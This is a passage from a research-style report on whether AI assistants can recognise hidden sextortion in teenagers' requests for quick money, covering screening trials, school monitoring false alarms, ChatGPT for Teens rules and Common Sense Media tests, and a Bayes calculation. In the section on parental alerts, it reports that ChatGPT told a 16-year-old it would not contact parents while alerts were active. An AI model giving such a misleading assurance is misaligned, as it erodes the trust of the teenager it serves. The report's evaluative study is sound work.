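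Cochrane considers the evidence insufficient to justify screening every woman and suggests training clinicians to ask those who show signs of abuse. The two positions are closer than they seem, because both reviews found that identifying a victim achieves little unless effective help follows. An assistant that detects extortion but only gives a hotline number could likewise achieve little.

This comparison may be too pessimistic for sextortion, because information could matter more to a sextorted boy than to a woman with a violent partner. She may share a home, money and children with her partner, and a leaflet does not change that. A boy whose extortioner is a stranger abroad can act on advice within minutes by holding off on the payment, saving the messages and waking a parent. None of these trials tested whether information matters more in such cases.

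### From a clinic to a chat

Clinicians can usually explain who will learn what a patient tells them. The researchers testing the ASQ interviewed patients without a parent in the room, but warned patients that they would tell the parents about any safety concerns. An assistant can be equally honest only if it knows whether the service might alert a parent or let staff read the conversation. If it promises secrecy and a parent then gets a message, the teenager has good reason not to trust it again.

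It also cannot make sure the teenager is alone. The USPSTF warns that a violent partner may overhear the answers in a virtual visit. Some extortioners demand constant contact, so one might be on a video call while the victim types.

Typing doesn't necessarily make disclosure less likely. Cochrane found no significant difference in how much partner violence was detected by face-to-face questions and by computer or written ones, though the estimate was imprecise. An assistant could also be more consistent than clinic staff, who gave the brochure to little more than half of their patients despite weekly feedback from the researchers. But a teenager who often asks about gift cards might start to ignore a repeated message, as some people seem to do with bank warnings.

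Clinics and assistants differ most in what they can do after a teenager answers yes. In the ASQ study, a patient whose answers raised concern had a psychiatric assessment in the same emergency department. In the school trial, clinicians could connect a student with an advocate. An assistant can suggest a hotline or help the teenager work out what to say to a parent, but it cannot take him to someone on site who will take over.

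### Asking about sextortion itself

No published study seems to have tested whether asking young people about sextortion helps or harms them. Surveys have asked thousands of them directly, and many reported it, so at least some victims will answer a plain question. But these surveys were designed to count victims, and most of those who reported sextortion were probably describing something that was already over, so a boy facing a blackmailer's deadline may react quite differently.

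A trial could settle some of this by randomly varying how an assistant responds to teenagers' requests for fast money. It could compare how many victims disclosed a threat or contacted a hotline, and how many other users were offended or left. A comparison group that received no safety information would be hard to justify, because some of its members might be under threat that night. Researchers could instead compare a direct question with information for everyone, which would also fill the gap in the school trial.

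## School monitoring software: what false alarms did to pupils

Many US schools use software such as Gaggle, GoGuardian and Bark to scan students' emails, documents, chats and searches, mostly for hints of suicide, violence or bullying, and alert adults when it finds them. GoGuardian alone covers about 27 million students, according to *The free school laptop comes home with a spy inside* (Komando, 2026). In a summer 2025 survey for *Hand in Hand*, a report by the digital rights nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, 89 percent of teachers said their school monitored students' online activity, but only 50 percent of parents said the same of their child's school.

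Schools have used monitoring software on a very large scale to guess from teenagers' words that something is wrong. An assistant would be making the same kind of guess about a hurried request for $200. However, none of the published alert counts separates out sextortion, and extortioners often write to a teenager's own phone, which most of this software does not monitor. In this section, a false alarm is any alert about a student who is neither in danger nor dangerous.

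### How an alert reaches the school, the parents or the police

*'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation by The Seattle Times and the Associated Press, describes how Gaggle works. An algorithm scans what students write or search for on a school device at any hour, and on a personal device while they are logged in to a school account. When it detects a possible problem, it sends a screenshot to a human reviewer. If the reviewer thinks the problem may be serious, Gaggle alerts the school, by phone if the danger seems imminent. In rare cases when nobody at the school answers, Gaggle may ask the police to check on the student. Otherwise the school decides what to do. A counselor in Vancouver, Washington, said the district contacted parents immediately in about half of cases.

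Other companies skip some of these steps. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies. Ten said they used AI to flag students' activity, and four did not explain how they generated alerts. Twelve offered monitoring around the clock. Only six mentioned human reviewers, though that count may be too low, because the paper lists Gaggle among the companies without any, while Education Week (2021) reported that Gaggle used trained reviewers.

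A reviewer has a screenshot and usually knows nothing about the student. Gaggle's process does not require anyone to ask the student what the words meant before the school gets the alert.

### How many alerts were wrong

*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports an Associated Press analysis of records from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas. Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in 10 months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them nonissues. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework.

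If Gaggle's reviewers had already screened these alerts, the algorithm alone must have been wrong even more often. The remaining third may also include students who were not in danger, since officials could have kept an alert open for something minor. The ASQ suicide questionnaire did about as well, by a stricter standard, with emergency patients who had physical problems, but those patients were answering direct questions.

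Figures from other districts are harder to compare. All of these districts used Gaggle except New Franklin, which uses Bark.

| District | Period | Alerts | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | 10 months | More than 1,200 | Almost two-thirds were nonissues |
| Vancouver, Washington | October 2023 to October 2024 | Nearly 2,200 students flagged | About 10% of all students |
| Owasso, Oklahoma | 2023–24 school year | Close to 1,000 | 281 concerned suicide and 168 harassment |
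| Polk County, Florida | Four years | Nearly 500 | 72 involuntary hospitalizations followed |
| New Franklin, Missouri | Since 2022 | Hundreds of thousands | The district has about 400 students |

Polk County has more than 100,000 students, so its alerts were far rarer per student than Vancouver's. The gap is too large to come from differences between teenagers in Florida and Washington, and probably reflects the software's settings and what each district counted. In New Franklin, even 200,000 alerts would mean 500 for every current student, so many that staff could easily overlook a real one. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*, reprinted from the news outlet The Beacon, quotes a New Franklin technology director who looks for patterns and gives priority to students whose earlier alerts could have been serious.

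Many false alarms came from ordinary schoolwork or conversation. At Vancouver's School of Arts and Academics, about one in four students set off an alert, perhaps because they write more fiction. One was a sophomore whose short story had a mildly violent scene. Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides?* (2024), which summarizes a New York Times report from Missouri, describes false alarms over messages about hunting trips, research into the Ku Klux Klan and a play by Oscar Wilde. An administrator there arrived at work one day to find 26 alerts from students researching suicide for a class. A lesson on sextortion could trigger similar false alarms in a system that looked for leaked photos and gift cards.

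No independent study seems to have measured how accurate these products are yet. RAND researchers wrote in Time that nobody had studied how often the programs flagged the wrong students, how often they missed students at risk, or what happened to students after an alert. Companies usually keep their accuracy data private, according to the Knight Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University.

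Schools have a reason to tolerate false alarms, because the harm falls mostly on students and a district that ignores a real warning may face a lawsuit. Jeff Patterson, Gaggle's chief executive, told Bryan and Lurye that a school will be held liable if a student makes a threat on its systems. *Automated Student Monitoring and Equal Access to Public Education*, a law review article, notes that monitoring gives officials a defense when they fail to detect a threat.

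### What happened to students after an alert

In August 2023, friends chatting with a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her about her tanned complexion and called her Mexican. She replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle's software flagged the joke because the chat was tied to her school email, and police arrested her before the morning was over. According to her parents' lawsuit, she was interrogated and strip-searched, and could not talk to them until the next day. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

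The software was only partly responsible. A Tennessee law passed that year required any threat of mass violence against a school to be reported to police immediately. Patterson told Lurye that the school had not used Gaggle as intended and that he wished the incident had been "a teachable moment."

Police also came to the home of a 17-year-old in Connecticut, according to The New York Times' *Spying on Student Devices, Schools Aim to Intercept Self-Harm Before It Happens*. Three officers rang the doorbell in the middle of the night because software had flagged her as an urgent self-harm risk. Her parents woke her for questioning, and within minutes it was clear that the flagged words came from a poem she had written years earlier. Her mother called the visit "one of the worst experiences of her life."

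Other false alarms did less damage. In Lawrence, the principal's office summoned students from a photography class because Gaggle had flagged their pictures as nudity. The pictures had already disappeared from their school accounts, but some students had copies that proved the software wrong. A counselor in Vancouver welcomed false alarms as a chance to meet students she did not know. The harm depends heavily on whether the student has a friendly conversation with a counselor or is interrogated by police.

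Punishment is common, though surveys do not show how much of it is undeserved. In 2024 surveys of teachers and students reported in *Out of Step* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2025), 49 percent of teachers at schools with monitoring said a student had gotten in trouble for something they did online. Students with disability plans were more likely than others to be punished for how they reacted when an adult confronted them (33 percent versus 27 percent). A frightened victim of sextortion might also react badly to a sudden accusation.

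Police involvement seems to have become less common. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Off Task* (2023), 38 percent of teachers knew of a student whom police had contacted because of monitoring. Laird and colleagues found that police involvement had fallen since 2022, and *Hand in Hand* reports no increase in 2024–25.

### When an alert exposes something else

Even when the danger is real, an alert can also reveal an unrelated secret. In Durham, North Carolina, an LGBTQ+ advocate told the school board that a Gaggle alert about self-harm had outed a student to an unsupportive family. The board voted in 2023 to stop using the software. In Vancouver, alerts may have outed at least six students to school officials.

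Laird and colleagues asked students at monitored schools whether the software had outed them or someone they knew, and 18 percent of LGBTQ+ students and 10 percent of other students said yes. These figures do not measure how many students the software outed, because several classmates may know about the same case. The survey came more than a year after Gaggle announced that it would stop flagging words such as "gay" and "lesbian," which evidently did not end the outing of students across the industry.

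The risk is similar in sextortion. LGBTQ+ teenagers in Thorn's survey had experienced sextortion twice as often as other teenagers. A parent who is alerted to a threat to share their son's photo may also learn that he thought he was sending it to another boy. If he had been able to tell his parents himself, he might have mentioned only the threat.

Alerts also leave records that can leak. Gaggle stored screenshots behind links that needed no password, and Vancouver's schools accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents. Gaggle now restricts access to each screenshot after 72 hours. It leaves the links open until then so that staff who receive an alert at night can open it quickly.

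### Students who stopped writing, and students who wrote on purpose

Monitoring can make teenagers less open. When Zoe Reiland, a student in Owasso, learned about Gaggle, she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. "I was too scared to be curious," she told reporters. The Vancouver counselor thought Gaggle was good at catching suicide risk and self-harm, but said students find ways around it once they know it is flagging them. According to the Knight Institute, journalism students in Lawrence persuaded their district to exempt their files because they feared that monitoring would discourage critical reporting.

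In Durham, a teacher promised a student that an assignment about mental health would be confidential. The monitoring software Gaggle then alerted officials to something private in it. A classmate told the school board that neither the teacher nor the students had known about the software.

These accounts do not show how many students hold back, but they suggest that a teenager who has learned that certain words alert an adult may leave those words out when talking to an assistant. The Future of Privacy Forum (2021) warned that students might avoid searching for help they need on school devices. An extorted boy who fears that a chatbot will also alert an adult has one more reason to ask only about the $200 and not mention the extortion.

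Other students have used monitoring to ask for help. Susan Enfield, a former superintendent near Seattle, described a middle school student, possibly a victim of trafficking, who wrote messages knowing that Gaggle would flag them to a staff member. In GoGuardian's *Beacon's Role in Saving Lives in Neosho Schools*, a page promoting its suicide-alert product, a counseling director in Missouri says students know about the software and some type things on purpose. These students wanted an adult to read what they wrote, unlike students who don't know about the monitoring or who know and fear it.

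### Students whom alerts reached in time

The New York Times describes a 16-year-old in Neosho, Missouri, who texted a friend one night that she planned to kill herself. The software alerted the head counselor, who told the police, and an officer woke her mother. The girl had already begun her attempt when they reached her, and they rushed her to the hospital. Her mother had not known that the school was monitoring what her daughter typed.

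Tracy Clements, Neosho's former counseling director, told The Beacon about an earlier alert. She could not reach the student's parents, so she drove to the house, where she found signs that the danger was real. Until then she had doubted the software would be useful.

Both accounts are detailed and come from people who were there. Nobody can prove what would have happened without the alerts, but in the first case an attempt was already under way while the family slept, so the alert very plausibly saved her life.

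The companies' totals are much less convincing. Gaggle once said it had saved 1,408 lives in a year. According to Education Week, the company based this figure on reports from school districts, flagged writing that contained a clear suicide plan, or both. But some students who write down a plan would have survived without an alert. GoGuardian says that counties using its product have 26 percent lower youth suicide rates, but those counties may differ from others in many ways.

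According to Neosho's own figures, the district averaged two student suicides a year before it adopted GoGuardian's product and had none in the four years after. That is unlikely to be chance if the underlying risk stayed the same, but the risk may have fallen for reasons other than the software. Clements gives some of the credit to earlier community work that taught students coping skills and where to find help.

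Schools also need staff who can respond to alerts. Vancouver pays $328,036 for three years of Gaggle, about the cost of one extra counselor. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote RAND's 2023 study of these products, told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts will not improve suicide prevention if a school has too few counselors.

### Telling an adult or asking the teenager

Most of the harm documented here happened after the software alerted somebody else. An assistant can ask the teenager what is happening before anyone else gets involved. The girl in Connecticut could have explained that her poem was old, and the girl in Tennessee that she was joking. But a student in real danger can also say that nothing is wrong, and the girl in Neosho might have done so. An assistant that always accepted that answer would miss some of the students whom alerts have identified.

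Alongside, a school wellness program that includes a chatbot, combines the two approaches. According to *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth*, when the bot detects possible signs of serious harm, it tells the student about the concern and asks, "did I get that right?" If the student confirms a severe problem, the bot suggests a hotline, helps make a safety plan and notifies school staff. If the student says no, a clinical team member reviews the chat within 24 hours. A 24-hour wait would have been too long for Jordan DeMay, who died less than two and a half hours after the first demand.

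The schools' experience therefore applies more directly to parental alerts, such as those ChatGPT can send, than to questions in a chat. A teenager can ignore a question or close the window, but can't take back an alert that a parent has already read. But the two are hard to separate if answering a question can trigger an alert. A student who has already been caught off guard by monitoring on a school laptop may assume that any answer will be reported.

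## ChatGPT for Teens: what the assistant is told to notice and what tests found

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026. It is a set of instructions, filters and features that ChatGPT turns on for accounts that seem to belong to 13-to-17-year-olds, not a separate app or model. An extorted teenager who asks an AI assistant for help getting money may well be using this one. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, reports in its assessment *ChatGPT for Teens* that 67 percent of 9-to-17-year-olds have used AI chatbots, and that young people mention ChatGPT far more often than any other.

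OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promises extra protections around sexually explicit or graphic material and subjects such as eating disorders, self-harm, dangerous activities and violence. A 15-year-old who asks only how to get $200 by tonight has not mentioned any of these subjects.

### The written rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company's models should behave. Its aims include empowering people and preventing the models from causing serious harm to users. A list of quick ways to raise $200 may serve the first aim but work against the second if the user needs the money to pay an extortioner.

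In December 2025 OpenAI added its Under-18 Principles. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out four commitments behind them:

- Give teenagers' safety priority over other goals.
- Promote real-world support, including offline relationships and trusted resources.
- Treat teens like teens, without condescending to them or treating them as adults.
- Be transparent by setting clear expectations.

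The first two commitments are reasons for telling a teenager where to get help with threats. The third is a reason not to treat every 15-year-old who needs money as a child in danger. There is no commitment on how strong a sign of danger must be before the assistant brings it up.

The principles also call for extra care in certain areas, including "requests to keep secrets about unsafe behavior," which comes close to sextortion. This clearly applies if a boy writes that he is paying someone who is threatening him and asks how to hide it from his mother. If he asks only how to sell his console without his parents knowing, the message mentions a secret but no unsafe behavior. Common Sense Media notes that the assistant also should not help a minor hide symptoms or communications from a trusted caregiver. That rule would fit a request to hide messages better than a request to hide a sale.

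In March 2026 OpenAI published six teen safety policies for other developers. They are prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that classifies text according to a written policy. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) lists their subjects as graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities and challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods and services. None covers the extortion of teenagers, so a developer who adopted only these six would have no policy on it. OpenAI says the six do not reflect all of its internal policies, so ChatGPT may have rules on extortion that outsiders cannot see.

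OpenAI has also begun to publish tests of how its models treat teenagers. The first appeared in August 2026, when OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 and released a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks. OpenAI lists self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and services, and sexual content as the areas for these tests, but not extortion. It ran its safety tests at the models' lowest reasoning settings because most people use ChatGPT that way. A teenager with a quick question about gift cards would probably use those settings too, but a model that reasons very little may be less likely to connect that question with an earlier one about a photo.

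Even a clear rule would not guarantee the right reply. When OpenAI tested how well its models follow the whole Model Spec, GPT-4o complied 72 percent of the time and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 percent. The tests also cover personality and tone, so the remaining 13 percent are not all safety failures.

Anthropic, by contrast, does not allow anyone under 18 to use its assistant, Claude, and has been working on ways to detect and disable underage accounts. A 15-year-old who gives his age while asking for money could therefore lose his account while he is being extorted. If the message closing the account included a hotline number, he would at least have a way to get help.

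### Age prediction and image reminders

Many teenagers give a false age online, so OpenAI also estimates users' ages. *Our approach to age prediction* lists signals including how long the account has existed, when the person is usually active, how they use ChatGPT over time and what age they state. *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics they discuss, and explains that the estimate can move an account into the teen version even if its owner has given a date of birth. OpenAI says it will choose the teen version when it is unsure. Adults placed there by mistake can verify their age through an outside company, for example with a selfie.

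Common Sense Media's testers registered several ChatGPT accounts as 19-year-olds and then wrote like young teenagers, sending about 1,000 prompts over seven days on subjects such as locker combinations, puberty and middle-school homework. None of the accounts switched to the teen version, even when testers said they were 13. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged that age in its replies.

A system that relies on patterns over time may need more than a week, but a victim with a deadline tonight cannot wait that long. If the 15-year-old in the constructed example had registered as an adult, ChatGPT might take his age into account in its reply even though his account lacked the teen protections. But the most urgent advice is the same for victims of any age.

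According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Teens*, another new feature may caution teenagers before some uploads against sharing private or sensitive images. For most sextortion victims this would come too late, because the extortioner already has an image. It might also discourage a victim from uploading a screenshot of the threats, which would help the assistant recognize the sextortion more than any other sign. But the caution is sensible if the screenshot includes the nude image, and the victim can describe the messages instead.

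### When ChatGPT alerts a parent

ChatGPT can alert a parent only if the parent and teenager have linked their accounts. Alerts began in September 2025 and at first covered only self-harm. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explains that software looks for possible signs of self-harm, a small trained team reviews them, and OpenAI contacts the parents if the team finds signs of acute distress. OpenAI expected some false alarms but thought it better to alert a parent "than to stay silent."

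OpenAI has since added two other triggers for parent alerts. According to an update on the Chinese edition of that announcement, OpenAI's *家長控制簡介* (2025), from July 2026 the company also notifies parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity. These alerts are not meant to cover fiction, gaming or general anger, the kind of writing that has set off false alarms in schools. Alerts about disordered eating followed in September.

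OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists these three triggers and none for extortion or sexual exploitation. The parents of an extorted boy would probably get an alert only if he also wrote something that suggested self-harm. The alert would name the type of concern without quoting the conversation, so they might learn that he could hurt himself but not that somebody was demanding money. This protects his privacy better than a school's screenshot would, but his parents would still have to find out what was wrong, perhaps with little time left.

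OpenAI aims to send an alert within an hour, according to Common Sense Media. An alert that fast could have come in time for a victim in Jordan DeMay's position if it woke his parents, but not for a victim in the position of Braden Markus, who died less than 30 minutes after the first contact.

Parents can also set Quiet Hours, when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT. DeMay received the first demand at 1:23 a.m., an hour when many parents might block the app. A victim threatened during Quiet Hours would have to look for advice elsewhere.

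### How ChatGPT replied to teenagers in crisis

Common Sense Media ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them before the August launch and half after it, and rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. The most detailed results come from 390 different prompts about mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that replies to 201 of these should include a crisis resource. Testers sent the prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent.

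These results are about mental health, not sextortion. The table shows what share of replies to the 201 prompts contained each kind of help.

| What the reply contained | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
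| Encouragement to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the referrals the psychiatrists wanted. However, a reply counted as a miss if it told the teenager to talk to a parent but named no other resource. About 12 of the 201 replies failed to suggest a trusted adult, so at least 40 of the roughly 52 misses did suggest one. That is encouraging for sextortion, because telling an adult is central to the advice NCMEC and others give victims.

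The launch seems to have made little difference to the overall rate, which fell from 77 to 74 percent. That is a difference of about six prompts and could be chance. The fall in hotline referrals, about 20 prompts, is less likely to be chance. But OpenAI had also updated GPT-5.6 in August, and Common Sense Media acknowledges that it cannot separate the effects of the teen settings from those of changes to the model.

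The results varied greatly by topic. After the launch, replies named a hotline for 77 percent of the relevant prompts about suicide and self-harm but only 3 percent of those about depression. ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, although the experts thought none of them needed one. Because a general medical resource counted as a crisis resource, some of those replies may have only suggested seeing a doctor. Common Sense Media is concerned that teenagers who see too many referrals may stop reading them.

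If referrals depend so heavily on the topic, a question about gift cards may not prompt one, even when the details are worrying. Common Sense Media recommends naming a hotline for every serious prompt about suicide, eating disorders or psychosis, "not only when the prompt contains explicit trigger language." The recommendation suggests that teenagers who described a crisis less directly were less likely to get a hotline number, though the assessment does not give separate rates.

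Before the launch, virtually all of ChatGPT's replies to the 201 prompts contained a question, often about whether the teenager was in immediate danger. Afterward, only 13 percent did. For hidden sextortion, losing these questions may matter more than losing the hotline numbers, because an assistant that does not ask what the money is for, or whether anyone is pressuring the teenager, has to rely on the teenager to volunteer that information.

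The new replies were about half as long but harder to read. On the same set of mental health prompts, the average reading level rose from about eighth grade to nearly tenth. A 15-year-old who is being threatened may struggle with text he could follow when calm, and one who is still learning English may struggle too.

In one test, a supposed 13-year-old described signs of psychosis, then said it was a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from memory, though it also recommended talking to an adult. An extorted teenager might also take back a disclosure, out of shame or because the extortioner told him to. If the assistant erases the record, a request for another $80 the next day will look like a first request.

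When testers described a possible danger from another person, such as a stranger online, ChatGPT reliably pointed them to a trusted adult and often listed options. Common Sense Media gives no percentage, and the testers had described the danger openly. Still, the finding suggests that a sextortion victim who says someone is threatening him would at least be advised to tell an adult.

Sexual exploitation is also one of the five severe harms in the assessment. ChatGPT fell below the 95 percent threshold for detecting a crisis on three of them: suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and disordered eating. The assessment contains no separate figure for exploitation and no mention of sextortion, so the absence of exploitation from that list does not show that ChatGPT met the threshold for it.

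### Why the test accounts sent no alerts

Common Sense Media tested the parental alerts separately, using more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents. Testers played four invented teenagers in crises involving suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All included explicit disclosures, but no parent account received an alert.

After reviewing a draft of the assessment, OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can be sent. It has since added this requirement to a help article, and its page now says this may take "up to a few hours." Common Sense Media checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for more than three hours and others for less. It stood by its conclusion but does not say how many accounts were in each group. The accounts linked for less time could not have produced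 an alert, so only results from the others count against OpenAI.

In its longer tests, Common Sense Media received four alerts. Two came before the launch, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, from an account that sent 990 prompts over several weeks. The other two came after the launch from a different account, each within an hour of testing on the topic. Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend more on a history of worrying conversations than on how serious any one message is. That may be right, but the accounts with a long history also had much more time to get past the linking delay. A fairer test would link the accounts several days ahead, use them only for homework, and then disclose a crisis once.

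The alerts also did not include the date or time of the conversation. This would be a serious gap in a sextortion case, where a parent needs to know whether the danger arose last week or in the last 20 minutes.

On a 16-year-old's linked account with alerts turned on, ChatGPT said it would not contact the teenager's parents. This was technically true, because OpenAI sends the alerts after its staff review them, but few teenagers would see the difference. A boy who confided in ChatGPT because of that assurance could feel tricked if his mother then got an alert.

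### Danger that the request does not mention

Most of the disclosures in these tests were explicit. In two of the alert scenarios, however, the invented teenager asked for something harmful, was refused, and then asked again in a more innocent way, such as by presenting it as a question for a school project. ChatGPT could see the earlier request, and Common Sense Media reports that it generally did not give harmful instructions. An extorted teenager may start with the innocent version, so the conversation would contain no earlier warning signs.

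In a September 2026 safety overview, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in severe cases where the risk "emerges from the broader context rather than an explicit request." OpenAI also reports that it refuses fewer harmless requests. Improving on both is an advance, because a model can easily become safer by refusing more of everything.

But the comparison covers unsafe requests, where a good reply withholds something. Asking how to buy a gift card is not unsafe, and refusing to explain it would not protect a victim, who would probably look the answer up elsewhere and still not know where to get help. A model that has become better at detecting a would-be attacker's cover story may be no better at noticing that a boy asking about gift cards is frightened.

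KORA, a list of the risks AI poses to children, uses a more suitable standard for self-harm. It counts inadequate responses as a risk, as well as content that encourages self-harm. By the same standard, a cheerful list of ten ways to make $200 could be a failure if the rest of the conversation pointed to blackmail, even though every item was harmless.

### What a test of hidden sextortion would need

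A single message is a poor basis for such a test. The constructed request for $200 gives a model no way to recognize a victim, so a model that scored well would only be making the same guess as the testers. The test should use conversations in which signs appear gradually. A teenager might ask for $200, then ask whether sending half would give them more time, and then ask whether blocking someone deletes the photos in a chat. Testers could record when the assistant first mentions threats or offers help.

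Each of these conversations would need an innocent counterpart with the same sum, deadline and wish for secrecy, such as one about a broken phone or a surprise present. Otherwise an assistant could get a perfect score by warning everyone who mentions money. Testers should report missed cases and false alarms separately, as the studies of the ASQ suicide questionnaire do. A single accuracy figure would depend on the share of victims in the test, which may differ from the share among real users.

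People who work with sextortion victims should decide beforehand what a good reply contains. Common Sense Media's scoring would not be enough, because it would count a reply that gave only the 988 crisis line as a success. That number could save the life of a suicidal victim, but the reply would leave out that paying rarely ends the demands, that the messages are evidence and that NCMEC can help. A reply should also score lower if it accuses the teenager or ignores an ordinary question.

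The invented victims should vary as much as real ones do. Some should be girls, some should face threats from an ex-boyfriend or a classmate, and some should never have sent a photo. Several should lie when the assistant asks what the money is for, because extortioners coach their victims. Others should describe the nude image plainly, to check whether a filter against explicit content blocks the reply they need.

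Testers would also have to vary the accounts. The same 15-year-old could use an account with his real age, one registered to a 19-year-old, and one with memory turned off. Testers would need to run each conversation several times, because an assistant may answer the same message differently each time. They would also need to test each new model. Most of the conversations should stay private. If they were published, developers could tune a model to the exact wording, and extortionists could learn which words to tell victims to avoid.

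## How often a suspicion would be right: a worked calculation

An assistant that notices a sign of extortion still has to judge how likely extortion is. The likelihood depends on how often teenagers with ordinary reasons write the same thing, and on how rare victims are among everyone who asks for fast money. Nobody has published either number, but a calculation with assumed values shows how much they affect the likelihood.

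### The signs in one table

The table lists the signs from the cases, hotline reports, bank warnings and forum posts. The second column is based on judgment rather than measurement.

| Sign in the request | What it adds | Innocent explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money needed within hours | A little or a moderate amount | A concert ticket, or a friend who wants repaying tonight | Clear in some of the best-known cases, but few hotline chat logs contain a fixed deadline |
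| An exact sum with no purpose | A little | A repair or ticket with a fixed price | A few cases |
| Parents must not know | A little, but more if the secret is a person or a threat | A surprise present, or a purchase the parents dislike | About half of surveyed victims told nobody offline, but most teenagers keep some secrets |
| A gift card code for someone else | A lot, especially if that person chose the card | A present for a friend who lives far away | Gift cards are common in hotline reports, but nobody has counted ordinary questions |
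| Cryptocurrency for an address someone supplied | A moderate amount | A purchase from an online seller | Hotline reports and a small survey disagree on how common it is |
| A cover story for a payment | A moderate amount | A surprise party | A warning from FinCEN, without numbers |
| A question about blocking or leaked photos at about the same time | A lot | A breakup | Mostly Reddit posts by adults |
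| A payment already made and a new demand | A lot, though it could be another scam | A debt repaid in parts | Cases, hotline reports and forum posts agree |
| A threat to share a picture | Almost enough on its own | A short story or schoolwork | It describes the crime itself |

Even the best data show only how often a sign appears in extortion cases, but the calculation also requires how often it appears in ordinary requests. Thorn found a countdown or deadline in 6.6 percent of hotline reports with chat logs. If teenagers who want money for something ordinary, such as concert tickets, mention deadlines a fifth as often, a deadline makes extortion about five times as likely. Thorn's figure also counts deadlines that extortioners wrote, which victims may not mention to an assistant.

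### Bayes' rule and three requests

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating an estimate when new evidence arrives. It dates from 1763, and Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh (2019), in *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation*, call it a cornerstone of interpreting medical tests. Its simplest form uses odds:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratios

Odds compare the number of victims with the number of other people. If 1 in 500 requests comes from a victim, the odds are 1 to 499. Dividing the first number by the sum of both turns the odds back into a probability. This extra step is a nuisance because most people are used to percentages, according to *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*, but multiplying percentages directly can give an impossible result, such as a probability above 100 percent.

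Consider three constructed requests:

- **Request A:** A 15-year-old asks for quick ways to earn money.
- **Request B:** A 15-year-old needs $200 by tonight and says his parents must not know.
- **Request C:** The same as B, plus a question about sending someone a photo of a gift card code.

All the inputs here are assumptions. Suppose 1 in 500 such requests involves hidden extortion, and the likelihood ratios are 5 for the deadline, 3 for secrecy and 20 for a code sent to another person. The $200 amount gets no weight.

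| Request | Likelihood ratios | Odds of extortion | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 1 to 499 | 0.2% |
| B | 5 × 3 = 15 | 15 to 499 | 2.9% |
| C | 5 × 3 × 20 = 300 | 300 to 499 | 37.5% |

Counting requests gives the same answer. Suppose 200 of 100,000 requests come from victims. If half of the victims and a tenth of the others mention a deadline, a ratio of 5, that leaves 100 victims and 9,980 others. If 30 percent of these victims and 10 percent of these others want secrecy, 30 victims and 998 others remain. If 20 percent of the remaining victims and 1 percent of the remaining others ask about sending a code, that leaves six victims and about ten others, so about 37.5 percent of the final group are victims.

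In this example, only six of the 200 victims send a request like C, so an assistant that waited for all three signs would miss the other 194. The 0.2 percent figure for A is also somewhat too high. Victims mention deadlines more often than others do, so a request that doesn't mention one is less likely to come from a victim. With these percentages, the figure for A falls to about 0.1 percent.

*Data processing of qualitative results from an interlaboratory comparison*, a study of tests for a plant disease, uses a common scale for likelihood ratios. Ratios from 2 to 5 change an estimate slightly, those from 5 to 10 moderately, and those above 10 greatly and often conclusively. The ratio of 20 for the gift card code is therefore large. It may be too high, because it exceeds the 15.2 for the ASQ suicide questionnaire, which asks about suicide directly. Even a ratio of 20 is far from conclusive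 when victims are this rare. Without the deadline and the secrecy, the code would raise the probability only from 0.2 to 3.9 percent.

### How fragile the result is

Small changes to the assumptions change the results a great deal.

| Assumptions | Request B | Request C |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.9% | 37.5% |
| Secrecy adds nothing once the assistant knows about the deadline | 1.0% | 16.7% |
| The ratio for the code is 5 instead of 20 | 2.9% | 13.1% |
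| The base rate is 1 in 5,000 | 0.3% | 5.7% |
| The base rate is 1 in 5,000 and secrecy adds nothing | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| The base rate is 1 in 50 | 23.4% | 86.0% |

The same words in request C could mean that extortion is very likely or very unlikely. An assistant that told a teenager or a parent there was a "37.5 percent chance" of sextortion would be claiming a precision it does not have. The order of the three requests is more reliable. C is more worrying than B, and B more than A, as long as each ratio is at least 1 and one of the signs in B is more common among victims.

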